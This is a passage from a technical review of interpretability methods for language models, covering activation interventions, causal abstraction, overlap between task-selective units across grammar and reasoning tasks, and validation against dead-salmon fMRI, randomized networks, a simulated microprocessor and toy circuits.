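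The same change to layer 16 could largely control the probe and have almost no effect on the model's answer, partly because the probe read the activations that the intervention had just altered, while the model's many later layers could dilute the change. A researcher who checked only the probe would have greatly overestimated the units' influence on behaviour. The second measurement was still only of a one-word label from a fixed list, so the study doesn't show whether these units affect the personality a model displays in conversation. The numbers may also be too favourable, because the researchers chose the units and tested them on the same 60 statements. Although each unit stayed within its usual range, pushing nearly a third of them to their extremes together probably produced states that no real sentence would.

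### From a cause to an explanation

Millière and Buckner defend interventions using an account of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. A treatment-control contrast can't establish that a unit directly causes a behaviour, because the treatment changes thousands of units at once. Setting one unit's activation directly comes much closer to the intervention Woodward's account describes.

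Under mainstream philosophical theories, activity in a network represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. A contrast or a probe tests only the first condition. In experiments on a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, researchers could read the state of each square from the activations. When they altered the activations so that an empty square registered as occupied, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. This is evidence for the second condition and arguably for the third, since the model was then using a false record of the board.

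Millière and Buckner acknowledge practical limits, including the computing these methods need and outside researchers' inability to intervene on models whose weights are secret. Vilas and colleagues raise the more basic objection that finding a cause doesn't explain how it works.

After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", many transformers predict "sat". Patching could reveal that two attention heads, a well-studied pair called induction heads, cause this, but explaining it requires knowing what each head does. At the word "sat", the first head records that the previous word was "cat". At the second "cat", the other head searches for a position with that record, finds "sat" and makes it more likely as the next word. Unlike a list of causes, this account also predicts that the heads will continue a repeated sequence even if its words never appeared together in training.

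Interventions can test a proposed account like this. In causal abstraction, researchers write the proposed steps as a simple program and make the same swap in the program and in the network. A program for agreement might record whether the subject is plural and then choose the verb. Copying that record from "The keys on the cabinet" into "The author near the windows" should make the program choose "are" over "is". If the researcher has found the activations that hold this record in the network, copying them from the first sentence into the second should make the network choose "are" too. The share of such swaps on which the program and network agree measures how well the program describes the network.

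## Comparing the units that many tasks recruit

Researchers can study how a network divides its work among many tasks by running the same kind of contrast for each task, keeping the highest-scoring units, and counting how many units each pair of tasks shares. If two grammar tasks share many units but neither shares many with arithmetic, the network probably handles grammar and arithmetic partly with different units. An ablation can show that one task depends on a set of units, but it reveals little about how the network divides its work among many tasks.

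### Measuring overlap

Suppose a researcher selects the top 1% of 131,072 units for each of two tasks. Each list has 1,310 units, and 262 units appear on both. The simplest measure is the shared fraction of each list, 262 / 1,310 = 20%. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of shared units by the number that appear on at least one list:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{262}{1{,}310 + 1{,}310 - 262} \approx 11\%$$

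If two lists of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their units, their Jaccard index is $J = s/(2-s)$. Some papers report the shared fraction and others the Jaccard index, so their figures can't be compared without converting them. The Jaccard index is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. If a list of 100 units lies entirely inside a list of 1,000, the index is only 10%.

Two random lists that each contain 1% of the units will share 1% of their members on average, which is a Jaccard index of 0.5%. Chance overlap grows with the length of the lists, and two random lists that each contain 40% of the units have a Jaccard index of 25% on average. *SelectInfer* (2026) listed the 40% of neurons that were most active on each task. The lists for different tasks overlapped by 24% to 26%, which the paper interpreted as tasks reusing some neurons. If the paper measured overlap with the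 Jaccard index, the tasks shared about as many neurons as chance would produce.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the overlap between circuits both as a Jaccard index and as a multiple of chance. A circuit is the set of network parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. The circuits found in repeated searches for one task had a Jaccard index of 0.53, or 205 times chance. For another task the index was higher, at 0.76, but only 45 times chance, because the circuits took up more of the network.

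The agreement between lists for a single task also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes 330 searches, with different settings, for the circuit for one task in GPT-2. The searches selected 464 connections at least once, but only 7 of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. When a method's results for one task vary this much, a low overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that the model handles them differently.

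### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They kept the top 1% of units for each phenomenon and reported the fraction that phenomena shared, so the overlap expected by chance is 1%.

They first checked how consistent each phenomenon's list of units was across different sentence pairs. Lists selected separately on two halves of the pairs shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1.03% when the labels were shuffled. When they divided the pairs into fifths, 21% to 84% of the units appeared on all five lists.

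Different phenomena usually shared far fewer units, with overlaps ranging from 0.05% to 86% across the 2,211 pairs. In no model was any unit on the lists for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was on 52. These models therefore don't seem to have a set of units that serves grammar in general. The clearest exception to this separation was agreement, where one word's form depends on another's:

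| Type of agreement | Shared with the same type | Shared with other types of agreement | Shared with other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and the word it refers to ("Katherine … herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

All these figures are well above the 1% for random lists, but random lists are not the most useful comparison, because changing any word in a sentence changes many activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3% on average. The 15.3% for pronouns is barely higher, while the 22.1% and 23.2% are more convincing. The agreement units also overlapped more with the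 word-swap units than with the units for other kinds of grammar. Some of the units that the types of agreement share may therefore be responding to a changed noun or verb rather than to the agreement rule.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma in Russian and Chinese. In Russian, different types of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other grammar. The Chinese results were mixed. Chinese requires a classifier between a number and a noun, and the right classifier depends on the noun's meaning. This kind of agreement, for instance, shared only 0.5% of its units with other types of agreement, less than the 2.1% it shared with other grammar.

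Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to have more overlap in their units for subject-verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46. But languages with similar grammar often also have similar words and spelling, which could explain some of the correlation.

### Whether the grammar units matter

Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on the same phenomenon by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The average hides large differences between models:

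| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. Ablation did not reliably reduce performance most on the phenomena whose units were most consistent between the two halves of the data. Finding the same units in both halves therefore does not guarantee that the model depends on them.

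Hanna and colleagues object to selecting units by differences in activation. In some language models, a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues argue that a contrast tends to select these units, and that setting them to zero damages the whole model regardless of what they represent. The shuffled-label control is good evidence against the claim that a contrast tends to select them.

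When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set units to an average value instead of zero, the loss was 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. The gap was about 2 points, compared with about 6 when units were set to zero. In five of the models, the average was so close to zero that the two methods were nearly the same, so the change probably comes from GPT2-XL and Gemma. Gemma also had the largest loss when units were set to zero.

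### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues compared a much wider range of abilities, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to score the neurons inside the feed-forward steps at the last token before the answer. This method accounts for a neuron's influence on the answer as well as its response. For each task, they kept the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and measured the overlap between tasks with the Jaccard index.

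The researchers then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another. For example, they might ask the model for 132 − 129 while giving the neurons selected for sorting numbers the values they would have had for 130 − 129. They never ablated the neurons selected for a task while the model did that same task.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
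|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The domains are only relatively separate. Random lists of this length would have a Jaccard index of 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as they would by chance.

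The bottom row also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning alone, the difference between within-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant. This is still a better result than that of the earlier contrast-based experiments, which failed to separate theory-of-mind units from arithmetic units. But most of these social tasks concern emotions, relationships or norms, and only one directly tests reasoning about what somebody believes.

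The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the formal reasoning score by 32.9 points, whereas setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2. With either method, losses were larger within domains than across them.

The small effect of language neurons on reasoning seems to conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' point that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words. The two studies probably selected units with different functions. Contrasting sentences with non-words can select units that the model needs to read a question at all. Both versions of a minimal pair are readable, so contrasting them mostly selects neurons that help choose between forms such as "is" and "are".

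One example of free writing fits this explanation. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model gave correct physics in faulty grammar when they set its language neurons to zero, and wrong physics in good grammar when they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question, and the researchers had to ablate the top 5% of neurons to make the errors visible.

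### Could the wording of the tasks explain the domains?

GPT-2, which Han and colleagues used to check for effects of wording, did poorly on the reasoning tasks. Guessing would get both versions of a pair right 25% of the time. GPT-2 got both right 77% of the time on language but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. The overlap between units recruited by tasks in the same domain was 2.7 times the overlap for tasks in different domains, but this ratio fell to 1.6 when the researchers removed the language tasks.

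This is evidence that wording isn't the whole explanation. But a small model that hardly responds to the change in the question may also have noisier neuron scores, and noise alone would reduce the overlap.

The researchers also used a regression to estimate how much more two tasks overlap when they belong to the same domain, after accounting for how similar their prompts are. The effect of domain was significant with all four measures of similarity they tried, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with a measure of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three cruder measures. Similarity in meaning therefore accounts for more of the overlap within domains than the cruder measures do.

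### A study that found less separation

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues found a much weaker division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five formal tasks, which test the form of language (such as giving the plural of an invented word), with five functional tasks, which use language for something else (such as naming a country's capital).

The goal for each task was to find the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every connection outside the circuit carried values from the control input. Suppose the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" is 2 after "The keys on the cabinet" and −4 after "The key on the cabinet", a gap of 6. The circuit then has to keep the score for the first phrase at or above −4 + 0.85 × 6 = 1.1.

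The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional ones. Part of the overlap came from the feed-forward steps, all of which appeared in every circuit. When the researchers removed the connections that all the circuits shared, the overall median fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

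They found a clearer division between formal and functional tasks when they ran one task's circuit on another task and measured how much of the normal performance it preserved. The median preserved was 11% from one formal task to another and 14% from one functional task to another, but only 1% or 5% between the two groups, depending on the direction. This measure can disagree with the Jaccard index because the index counts every connection equally, while performance depends mostly on the connections with large effects.

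Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found more separation, the most important probably being the unit of analysis. The connections in the 2025 study run between attention heads and whole feed-forward steps. If one feed-forward step contains some neurons for grammar and others for arithmetic, both circuits will include the step, and the overlap will hide the division inside it. Hanna and colleagues also tried smaller units, but these were numbers in the components' outputs, after the feed-forward step has compressed its neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues later found that accounting for a task takes far more units at this location.

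The circuits were also larger. They contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average, because they had to preserve 85% of performance, while Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons. Larger selections tend to include less specialized units. The models in the later study were also several times larger and had been trained to follow instructions. Neither study tested the other's models, so we can't tell how much these differences mattered.

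The grouping of tasks does not seem to explain the difference. "Functional" combines abilities that Han and colleagues kept apart, but combining their three kinds of reasoning in the same way, using their reported averages, would still give a clear division. The overlap would be about 7.7% within reasoning, 9.9% within language and 1.0% between the two.

The choice of tasks within each group may matter more. Three of the eight language tasks in the later study test agreement between a determiner and a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that such tasks share 69% of their units, equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 53%. If the three tasks overlapped that much here, their 3 pairs, out of 28, would account for more than half of the 9.9% average. The other 25 pairs would average about 5%, which is still well above 1.0%, but by a smaller margin. Hanna and colleagues reported medians, which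 a few near-duplicate tasks affect much less.

### How the cut-off, the format and the categories affect overlap

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with lists of different lengths. The last column below adds the Jaccard index expected for random lists.

| Neurons kept | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
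| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The difference was significant at every cut-off, but the domains look mostly separate in the first row and mostly shared in the last. The neurons' influence declines gradually down the ranking, so no single cut-off is correct, and reporting several gives a fairer picture than choosing one.

Coarse units can also make different tasks look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components. With one method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62, and those for a logic task and a task about who receives an object were identical.

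The same study found high overlap between tasks that shared a multiple-choice format, such as 0.46 to 0.86 between a colour-copying task and science questions. Differences in format can also reduce overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits.

This is a concern for the 46 tasks too. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a short answer. Three of the four logic tasks create their minimal pairs by changing "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?", so a neuron that responds to the word "wrong" could appear on all three lists even if it plays no part in logic. This is less of a concern for arithmetic, because the model used many of the same neurons for problems written in digits and in words.

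A factorial design could separate the effects of format and ability. For example, researchers could write both arithmetic and social questions in two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. If the two versions of the arithmetic task shared more neurons with each other than with the social questions in the same format, format couldn't explain that overlap.

The categories also come from the researchers. Han and colleagues assigned each task to the brain network that they expected to handle it, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been directly tested on people. Their significance test compares these categories with randomly shuffled ones, so it can't rule out that another grouping would fit better. When they had an algorithm group the tasks, they told it to make four groups, so it couldn't have produced three or six.

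Low overlap among a category's phenomena can at least count against that category. BLiMP takes its categories from linguistic theory, but its phenomena involving quantifiers, such as "every" and "at least", shared only 2.1% of their units with each other, compared with 3.0% with other phenomena.

Even a large overlap doesn't show that two tasks use the shared units in the same way, because one unit can represent several features. Ablating one task's units and testing the model on another task provides stronger evidence, and Han and colleagues did this for every pair of tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each phenomenon only with its own units. To show that the types of agreement depend on the same units, they would need to ablate the units for subject-verb agreement and see whether the model also makes more mistakes with "this" and "these".

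## Testing the method on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows in advance which neurons a language model uses for grammar or physics, so researchers can't check whether a localizer has picked the right ones. They can instead test the method by running the same experiment on a system people already understand, such as a computer chip, or on one where there is nothing to find, such as a dead fish or a network with random weights. If they also find apparently specialized parts in the dead fish or the random network, a similar result in a trained model is weaker evidence than it seemed.

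### A dead salmon in the scanner

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran an ordinary fMRI experiment on a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The treatment was 12 10-second blocks of photographs, and the control was the 12 seconds of rest after each block.

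The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001 and required at least three neighbouring voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) to pass it. The analysis found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. A typical scan covers about 130,000 voxels, of which about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

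Many neuroscientists skipped this correction. Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that 347 of 490 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. Researchers often relied instead on a strict-looking p-value threshold and a minimum cluster size. But the salmon paper cites simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels produced clusters from pure noise almost every time.

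The salmon's brain didn't respond to the photographs, so every difference between the conditions was noise, and a statistical correction was enough to remove it. A network with random weights is a harder test because its activations do depend on the input.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Suppose a researcher runs the sentence localizer on an untrained language model. Each token has a random vector that carries no information about its meaning. But some of the fragments that make up the non-words will be rare in the sentences, so any unit whose activation depends on the vectors for those fragments will have a different average in the two conditions. The difference is real. It would appear again with new sentences and non-words, and with enough inputs it would survive any correction for multiple comparisons.

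*Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used a localizer on untrained models to find out why such models match recordings of the human brain reasonably well. Because untrained models can match these recordings, a match between a model's language-selective units and the brain isn't enough to show that the model has learned to process language.

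Vision researchers have looked for face-selective units in untrained networks, with conflicting results. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* compared responses to faces and to other images in 100 networks with random weights. In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) responded more to faces at p < 0.001, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The share of face-selective units in the first two layers was no higher than chance.

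Chance therefore can't explain most of these units. Perhaps photographs of faces have a more consistent layout than photographs of assorted objects, and some random combinations of filters respond to that layout. Whatever the explanation, the networks were untrained, so they hadn't learned to recognize faces.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports face-, body- and scene-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. The study used pictures from a standard brain localizer. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond more to faces than to each of the other five kinds of image, with a t-value above 7. The selected units kept their preference on a separate set of images.

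The difference in thresholds alone could explain the disagreement. A t-value of 7 corresponds here to a p-value of about 7 in a trillion, while a Bonferroni correction for 43,264 units would require only about 1 in a million. A unit with a weak preference for faces could easily pass at 0.001 and fail at t > 7, so the same untrained network might have hundreds of face-selective units by one definition and none by the other. The two studies also used different networks and images, so comparing them can't show whether the thresholds caused the disagreement. Testing trained and untrained networks at several thresholds and reporting how many units pass in each network would be more informative.

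### Randomized networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from networks with random weights. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of such networks. In its own demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05). A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, just as it removed the apparent brain activity in the fMRI study of a dead salmon that the title refers to. The paper focuses more on effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

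The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized versions of it. If $k$ of the randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If 3 of 100 randomized networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

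The paper tries this on probes, which, much like a contrast along a direction, test whether the activations differ between kinds of input.

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | every layer better | no layer significantly better |
| Word class, such as noun or verb | BERT | every layer better | only the middle layers better |
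| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | clearly better | better by the last layers |

The first row doesn't mean that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The activations were averages over all the tokens in a text, and even with random weights such an average depends on which words the text contains. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible", even a random one, indicates a bad review. A probe that beats guessing may therefore show only that the words in a review reveal the reviewer's opinion.

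For the place names, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the blocks. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the randomized blocks. The trained blocks did somewhat better, and by the last layers their advantage over the randomized ones was about 25 standard deviations. So the model had learned something about geography in its blocks, but a probe on a late layer would also pick up a great deal of information that was already in the token vectors.

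Randomizing every weight shows what the architecture and the inputs produce without training, while randomizing everything except the token vectors shows what the blocks add. The paper also suggests rotating a layer's activations at random, which preserves all the information in them but changes the units. This would suit a localizer that records block outputs. If the top 1% of units after a random rotation have contrasts as large as the original top 1%, the layer responds to the treatment, but its individual units don't respond more strongly than random combinations of them. The test takes little compute because the researcher can reuse recorded activations.

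A randomized copy also has an advantage over GPT-2, which Han and colleagues used for comparison, because it is exactly the same size as the model under study. But it can't do any task, so an ablation can't reduce its performance. A partly trained version may be a better comparison for studying a particular ability. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. A trained network that does so has acquired the response through training but may not use it for anything.

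### A microprocessor running three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip, used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64, repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Another team had photographed a nearly identical chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each one. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated the first 10 seconds of each.

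In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two of the games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest stopped none.

No transistor is specialized for a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each one helps carry out a simple operation, such as addition. If only one of the three games uses a certain instruction while it starts up, the transistors for that instruction will appear to be specific to that game. The game does need them, but with three other games the same transistors might have been labeled differently or not at all.

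Even a double dissociation can mislead in this way. If disabling one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another does the reverse, then the games depend on different transistors, and the result can't be explained by one game being more fragile. But those transistors may serve operations unrelated to what distinguishes the games for a player. The same could be true of neurons that a language model needs for social reasoning but not for arithmetic.

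Jonas and Kording also measured tuning by counting how often each transistor switched on and plotting this against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently drawn. A small number of transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak like those of many neurons in the visual cortex. They show five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If one stage has a darker screen and also runs a different part of the program, every transistor that switches on more often in that part will appear to be tuned to dark pixels.

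This confound arose because nobody controlled the brightness, so it varied with the game, as did everything else the program was doing. In a treatment-control experiment, the researcher would have had the chip draw the same scene at two levels of brightness.

Other methods were partly right. An analysis of how activity in one region of the chip predicted later activity in another correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the chip's design to compare with, a researcher could not have told the correct finding from the error.

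### Would better-chosen behaviours have helped?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, use the microprocessor study to support their view that recording and lesioning can't replace a careful analysis of behaviour. But they also criticize the study's design. The chip ran for 10 seconds with no player, which they don't consider behaviour at all. They think a recording of a whole game would have been no more useful without a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game's requirements, such as moving the characters, keeping the score and responding to the joystick, and only then look for how the chip meets each one.

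Jonas and Kording concede part of this, saying that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled the code the chip was running, perhaps by making it repeat a single mathematical operation. The equivalent of a minimal pair would be two programs that differ in one instruction, so that one adds two numbers and the other only copies them. Comparing the two should help locate the circuits for addition. But to write these programs, the researcher must already suspect that the chip has such circuits.

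The chip is also a poor stand-in for a brain or a neural network because it is so fragile. Forcing on one randomly chosen transistor has a 44% chance of stopping every game, whereas ablating a random 1% of units did little harm to most of the language models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested. The chip experiment also recorded only whether the first picture appeared. A language model's accuracy can fall a little on one task and a lot on another, so researchers can measure how specific the damage is. Jonas and Kording might also have found a different number of essential transistors if they had forced each one off instead of on, just as zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results in a network.

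In other respects the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It has one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and Jonas and Kording could record and change anything in it. Researchers who study artificial networks have the same advantages, but the experiments on the chip show that these aren't enough when the conditions are badly chosen.

Even finding the right part would not explain how the part works. In a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist correctly traces faulty displays to damaged video cards but does not learn how a card produces a picture.

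### Testing the tools on artificial networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as a better test system than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs and respond nonlinearly, roughly as neurons do, and their weights come from training rather than from an engineer. Nobody knows how most trained networks work, but Lindsay considers this an advantage. A researcher who already knows that a chip contains adders may find them because of that knowledge and credit the method instead.

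Without a known answer, the test is whether a method leads to a correct prediction. Lindsay distinguishes four outcomes:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. The results give some intuition, but don't suggest a new experiment.
3. The results suggest a specific experiment.
4. The researcher runs that experiment, and it confirms the prediction.

One of Lindsay's examples is a network that recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images. A method might separate the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise patterns from the activations should make the network more accurate.

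Studies of localizers in language models amount to tests of this kind. The contrast between sentences and non-words reached the fourth level, since ablating the selected units damaged the models' grammar as predicted. The theory-of-mind contrast led to an equally clear prediction, which Jamaa and colleagues didn't confirm. Lindsay also cites earlier work on single units, which found that strong selectivity matters much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and can even accompany worse performance. This is a reason for caution about any method that ranks units by selectivity alone.

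Lindsay proposes trying each method on many networks that differ in architecture and task. Researchers would choose the combinations in advance and publish every result, including the failures. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023), a later review, collects studies in which researchers linked activity to behaviour by changing the network. In one study, an artificial agent learned to combine skills it already had. Ablating neurons that encoded the value of each action slowed this learning, while ablating other neurons did not. Such successes show that the approach can work, but they don't show how often the same methods fail.

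### Two routes to the same answer

A researcher can also build a system with a known mechanism and see whether the method recovers it. Mencattini and colleagues did this in their simulation with glasses and hats, where ordinary tests found the two planted effects along with many other features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit could keep only A and set B to 0, and the output would still always equal $X$. Keeping only B works just as well, and so does keeping both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out keeping both, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

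Setting the nodes directly distinguishes the tied circuits. When $X$ is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the real system outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. A circuit containing only A makes the same error when the researcher forces B to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

Adding two more nodes shows how the other experiments would do. Let C also copy $X$, but have no connection to the output. Let D always be 1, and let the output be 1 only if D is 1 as well as A or B. With $X = 1$ as the treatment and $X = 0$ as the control, the results are:

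| Node | Contrast | Fall in output when set to 0 in the treatment run | Rise in output when patched into the control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contrast selects A, B and C, although C has no effect on the output. Ablating one node at a time finds only D, and patching finds A and B but not D. Most localizer studies ablate all the selected units together. Here, setting A, B and C to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, which would seem to confirm the whole selection, including C.

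The paper calls the situation with A and B "overdetermination", where several causes are each enough to produce the result. It cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of whichever one the search returned. In the example, it is obvious which nodes to set to tell the explanations apart. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't yet have a general way to find the interventions that would expose it.
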